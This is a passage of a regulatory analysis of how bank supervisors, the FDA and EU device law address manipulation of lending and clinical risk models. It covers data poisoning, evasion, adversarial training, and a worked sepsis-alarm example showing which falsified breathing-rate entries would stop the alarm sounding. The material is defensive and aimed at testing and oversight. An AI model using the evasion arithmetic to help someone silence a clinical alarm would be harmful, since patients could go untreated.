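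A pass mark would have worse problems, because a bank could meet it without making its model more robust. If supervisors required that an attack turn no more than 5% of correctly rejected applications into approvals, a bank could comply by assuming in the test that applicants can't alter their income, by choosing a weak attack or by rejecting almost everyone. Like loan officers facing a cut-off rating, its developers would have a number to reach and control over the inputs used to calculate it.

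Supervision can also discourage lenders from using helpful models. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, describes the 2011 guidance as designed to fight the risk of using bad models, and the new guidance as recognising the risk of not using models at all. A small lender that could not afford the required tests might return to a written rule, which people can manipulate just as easily. Harker (2026) argues in another opinion article, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, that examiners already have some tools for ensuring that AI systems operate safely.

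These are good arguments against a uniform test with a pass mark, but weaker ones against requiring some kind of manipulation test. The main problem with leaving testing to banks is that a lender may see no reason to do it. Its overall default figures can appear normal, as in the example with 168 defaults, and the guidance it follows does not cover manipulation. The sales department may also prefer not to know, since the likely remedy would slow applications. There appears to be no public count of how many banks run such tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the voluntary approach is working.

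Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was concerned about cyberattacks, but the same limits would affect an examiner who found that a bank had never considered false applications. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves.

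A compromise would be to require a documented test for important lending models but let each bank specify the attacker, the fields and the budget. Supervisors would judge whether those choices were reasonable, as they already do for other model assumptions. This would avoid most of the harm of a pass mark, but it would still cost money and require examiners who can recognise a weak attack.

Examiners can ask about manipulation without new guidance. They could choose 50 approved applications that only just met the threshold and ask for every version that staff or applicants entered. If the bank has the earlier versions, the examiner can see within a day or two whether anyone kept changing the reported debts until the loan was approved. If the bank kept only the final versions, neither it nor the examiner can check for this kind of manipulation, and the examiner could ask the bank to start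 keeping every version.

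## What medical regulators ask about diagnostic and risk models

Bank examiners mostly look at models already in use, but a medical regulator can ask for evidence before a manufacturer sells a model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews only software that counts as a medical device, and it has chosen not to enforce its rules for some of that software. A tester who wants to know whether the FDA examined a hospital score for manipulation therefore first needs to find out whether the FDA examined the score at all.

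### Which scores count as devices in the United States

American law defines a medical device largely by its purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The formula that sets a Medicare insurer's payment predicts costs, so it falls outside this definition. Congress has also excluded software for billing and other hospital administration.

Some software that advises clinicians is exempt too. In guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

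1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from sensors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses and individual test results.
3. It gives a health professional options to consider, not a specific diagnosis or instruction.
4. The professional can check the reasons for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

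A model that uses only rows of numbers can still fail the first condition. One potassium result in a patient's record is medical information, but repeated readings can form a pattern. The guidance does not specify exactly how many readings make a pattern, but describes a continuum from a single sample to continuous monitoring.

A single risk score fails the third condition because it is one specific output. But if a single output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA exercises "enforcement discretion", which means that the software is still legally a device but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules, including review before sale. The table gives examples from the guidance and from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March.

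| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Device | Staff must act quickly |
| Reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate values and warns of deterioration | Device | It analyses a pattern, and staff must act quickly |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Device | It guides urgent decisions |
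| Predicts death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | Enforcement discretion | A doctor has time to review it |
| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Enforcement discretion | A doctor has time to review it |
| Suggests several intravenous fluids from daily blood results | Exempt, if a doctor can check the reasons | It offers options |

Whether the FDA regulates a score can depend more on the purpose its manufacturer claims than on the model inside it. The FDA would regulate the heart-disease score if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, but this is not a fixed rule. An official at the FDA briefing said that some 24-hour predictions may still leave enough time for review, and that using a score on intensive-care patients does not by itself make it a device.

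The lung-transplant example shows that enforcement discretion does not correspond to the risk of manipulation. German doctors had falsified the inputs to a transplant score to move patients up a waiting list, whereas the score in the FDA's example is meant for planning an operation with the patient. People would have a much stronger reason to falsify its inputs if a hospital used such a score to decide who got an organ.

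### What the 2025 draft on AI devices asks for

For AI models that it does regulate, the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* on 7 January 2025. Every page is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". It still seems to be a draft, since the law firm Hogan Lovells calls it one in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article recent enough to mention an FDA decision of February 2026.

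The draft lists seven AI risks that a cyberattack could cause or worsen: data poisoning, model evasion, copying a model or extracting details of its data, data leakage, overfitting, bias and declining performance.

The FDA asks manufacturers to add any risks specific to AI to their security risk report and threat model, and to describe controls such as access limits and encryption. They should also explain why their security tests suit the model's risks. At a minimum, they should carry out two tests:

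- Fuzz testing feeds the software malformed inputs, such as text in a field for sodium, to see whether it fails.
- Penetration testing has people try to break into the system.

Neither test searches for a valid record that changes the model's decision. When Sun and colleagues attacked an intensive-care model, the altered blood values were ordinary numbers in the right fields. A model could pass a fuzz test even if many such changes switched its prediction from survival to death. A reviewer could still ask for such a search, because a manufacturer that lists evasion as a risk would struggle to justify relying on two tests that do not check for it.

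The FDA suggests defending against evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs follow expected patterns. It warns that adversarial training can make a model less accurate and asks how the manufacturer has handled this. Simonetto and colleagues found such a loss of accuracy in some of the models they retrained.

The draft also suggests adversarial training against data poisoning, which is less convincing. Adversarial training relies on true labels, so it cannot correct a training set in which someone has marked sepsis patients as healthy. The other suggestions fit poisoning better. One is to store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which will no longer match if anyone changes the file. But a hash detects only later changes, so it would still match if a hospital's records were already false when the manufacturer received them.

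The FDA also suggests monitoring devices after sale for shifts in the input data, missing or duplicate values, and changes in users' behaviour. Such monitoring could reveal that a hospital had suddenly started recording many more cases of kidney disease. However, the agency generally does not require a monitoring plan for a device cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It may require a plan for a new type of device or as a condition of full approval.

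### Legal duties and recommendations on cybersecurity

The draft builds on the FDA's general cybersecurity guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which the agency reissued on 3 February 2026. The new version changes little. The agency used a procedure for minor changes or technical clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), and the professional society RAPS reports that the revisions align the text with a new rule on quality management. The rule took effect on 2 February and adopts the international standard ISO 13485.

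The guidance combines legal duties with advice. Some of the duties apply only to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyberattack. A sepsis alarm connected to a hospital's record system would probably qualify.

| What the manufacturer provides | Status |
|---|---|
| A plan for dealing with security weaknesses found after sale | Legal duty for cyber devices |
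| Processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure | Legal duty for cyber devices |
| A list of the software components | Legal duty for cyber devices |
| Software validation and risk management | Binding regulation |
| A threat model, a security risk report and diagrams of the system | Recommendation |
| Evidence about poisoning, evasion and other AI risks | Recommendation in a draft |

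Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has imposed cybersecurity duties on makers of cyber devices since March 2023. The FDA recommends a threat model as one way to help meet these duties, but manufacturers may use another method that satisfies the law.

The FDA recommends that threat models assume an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or replay messages. This assumption suits a score that receives its inputs from other machines, because an intruder could change a laboratory result from 4.0 to 1.5 before it reaches the score. The FDA also advises manufacturers to judge security risks by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past incidents are a poor guide to how often attacks will happen. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss an attack just because nobody has reported one.

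### The AAMI report and what reviewers ask

Manufacturers can find more detail on AI in *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (CR515:2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). According to its abstract, the report covers only threats specific to machine-learning devices, from data collection through design and use to maintenance. Hogan Lovells says it describes 15 types of threat, including poisoned data or models, inputs crafted to cause a wrong answer, attacks that recover training data, changes to a model's output, and compromised software from suppliers.

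AAMI (2026) announced in March that the FDA had added the report to its database of recognised standards. Arnett, who covers hospital technology, reports that the recognition took effect on 19 February 2026 and expects hospitals to ask vendors about the report when they buy or maintain equipment. Recognition lets a manufacturer cite the report in its application but does not oblige anyone to follow it.

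Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning, access to personal data, and how a company manages and controls its data. Companies are often surprised by the depth of the questions, some of which concern products that have only a USB port and never connect to the internet.

This account comes from lawyers who advise manufacturers and have a commercial interest in making the process sound demanding. They give no counts and quote no questions. Their account fits the published guidance, which also covers devices without a network connection. But they do not say whether reviewers ask for a measured success rate for an evasion attack or accept a written description of the controls.

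### Europe's wider definition of a device

European law has no exemption like the FDA's for software that lets a doctor check the basis for its recommendations. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally belongs at least to class IIa, the second-lowest of four main classes. It belongs to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU country, must assess the device before sale. A one-year mortality score that the FDA would exempt could therefore need outside assessment in Europe. An insurer's payment formula would not, because it has no medical purpose.

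MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance issued in June 2025 by the national device authorities and the EU's AI Board, explains how these rules combine with the AI Act. An AI device that needs assessment by a notified body is high-risk under the Act, but this does not move it into a higher medical device class. The manufacturer can put the evidence for both laws in one technical file, so the results of a manipulation test done for Article 15 of the Act could go into the file that the notified body already reads.

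The device regulation already requires software to perform reliably and repeatably in its intended use, and requires the manufacturer to set out security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. A notified body could therefore reasonably ask how a score behaves when a value is missing or wrong, and who can change the values it receives. Like Article 15's phrase "unauthorised third parties", the access rule does not cover a nurse who enters a false value, because the nurse is authorised to use the system.

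### A sepsis alarm and a false breathing rate

An invented example shows how these documents would apply to one model. A hospital's sepsis alarm reads the patient's heart rate from a monitor, the breathing rate from a nurse's entry, and lactate, a substance that often rises in severe infection, from the laboratory. It calculates

log-odds of sepsis = −8 + 0.03 × heart rate + 0.1 × breaths per minute + 0.5 × lactate

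The alarm sounds at a probability of 20% or more. A patient with a heart rate of 110, 24 breaths a minute and a lactate of 2.0 has log-odds of −1.3, or a probability of 21.4%, so the alarm sounds. If the nurse enters 18 breaths instead, the probability is 13.0% and the alarm does not sound, and even an entry of 23 would be low enough to prevent it.

A nurse who enters a respiratory rate of 18 because there was no time to count is making an ordinary error, but one who enters 18 to avoid the hour of extra tests that an alarm would bring is attempting evasion. The FDA would regulate this alarm, so the manufacturer would have to submit a security file.

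| What happens | Most relevant FDA advice | Would it catch the false value? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes the lactate result on the network | Assume a hostile network and protect the data's integrity | Probably, if the alarm verifies each message |
| A faulty connection records 240 breaths a minute | Fuzz testing and input checks | Yes |
| A nurse enters 18 breaths instead of 24 | Input checks | No, because 18 is a normal value |
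| A whole ward begins to enter 18 for every patient | Monitoring of inputs and users' behaviour | Perhaps, if the manufacturer receives the data |

Access controls would not help either, because the nurse is supposed to enter the breathing rate. A log would record who entered 18 and when, but not how fast the patient was breathing. The software could compare the entry with a monitor's estimate of the breathing rate, much as Leipzig's laboratory compared dialysis entries with other blood values.

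The FDA warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and includes cases where staff fail to act because nothing prompted them. An alarm that fails to sound may therefore be worse than no alarm, because a doctor who trusts it may not check the patient.

### A coder's entry and a mortality score

A score used for less urgent decisions may be better protected against a false entry, even though the FDA would not review it. Suppose a hospital uses diagnosis codes to predict which patients will die within a year, so that doctors can plan their care. A coder who adds a false diagnosis of heart failure to increase a payment also raises the patient's predicted risk of death, perhaps without knowing that the score exists.

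If the score meets the conditions for enforcement discretion, a doctor must be able to check the basis for the prediction. The FDA recommends that such software identify its inputs, state their data-quality requirements and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. A false code for heart failure might not trigger a warning, but a doctor who sees it listed as a reason for the high risk, and knows the patient's heart is healthy, can disregard the score.

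This safeguard depends on a doctor who has time to look and did not enter the false code.

### Whether the manufacturer should test for false entries

None of the FDA's advice discussed here clearly calls for a test of false but plausible entries by authorised staff. The draft's definition of evasion comes closest, but it refers to "cyber attackers", a term that does not readily describe a nurse. A reviewer who wanted such a test could find some support in the FDA cybersecurity guidance, which lists "reasonably foreseeable misuse" among the factors that determine how much security a device needs and recommends that the system diagrams define critical user roles. A manufacturer could use these passages to include nurses and coders in its threat model, but it could also leave them out and argue that it had followed the advice.

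Manufacturers cannot make hospital staff honest, and hospitals and professional boards already discipline people who falsify records. A false breathing rate on a paper chart would mislead a doctor too. These are good reasons not to hold the manufacturer responsible for a false entry, but weaker reasons not to ask it for a test. The manufacturer has the model and can measure how much each entry affects its output, whereas a hospital that buys the alarm may not be able to.

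The test would take fairly little work. The manufacturer could take the records of 500 past patients who had sepsis and for whom the alarm sounded, change only the values that a nurse types in, keep them within the normal range, and count how many of the alarms no longer sound. If the number is large, the manufacturer could take the breathing rate from a monitor or require a second count when the other values look worrying.

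The FDA allows a manufacturer to pass some remaining security risks on to users, but only after assessing the risks and telling users what they need to know. In this case, telling every nurse that an entry below 24 would have silenced the alarm would also show them how to silence it. The manufacturer could give the detailed results to the hospital's safety team, which audits records, and tell nurses only that the alarm depends heavily on an accurate count.
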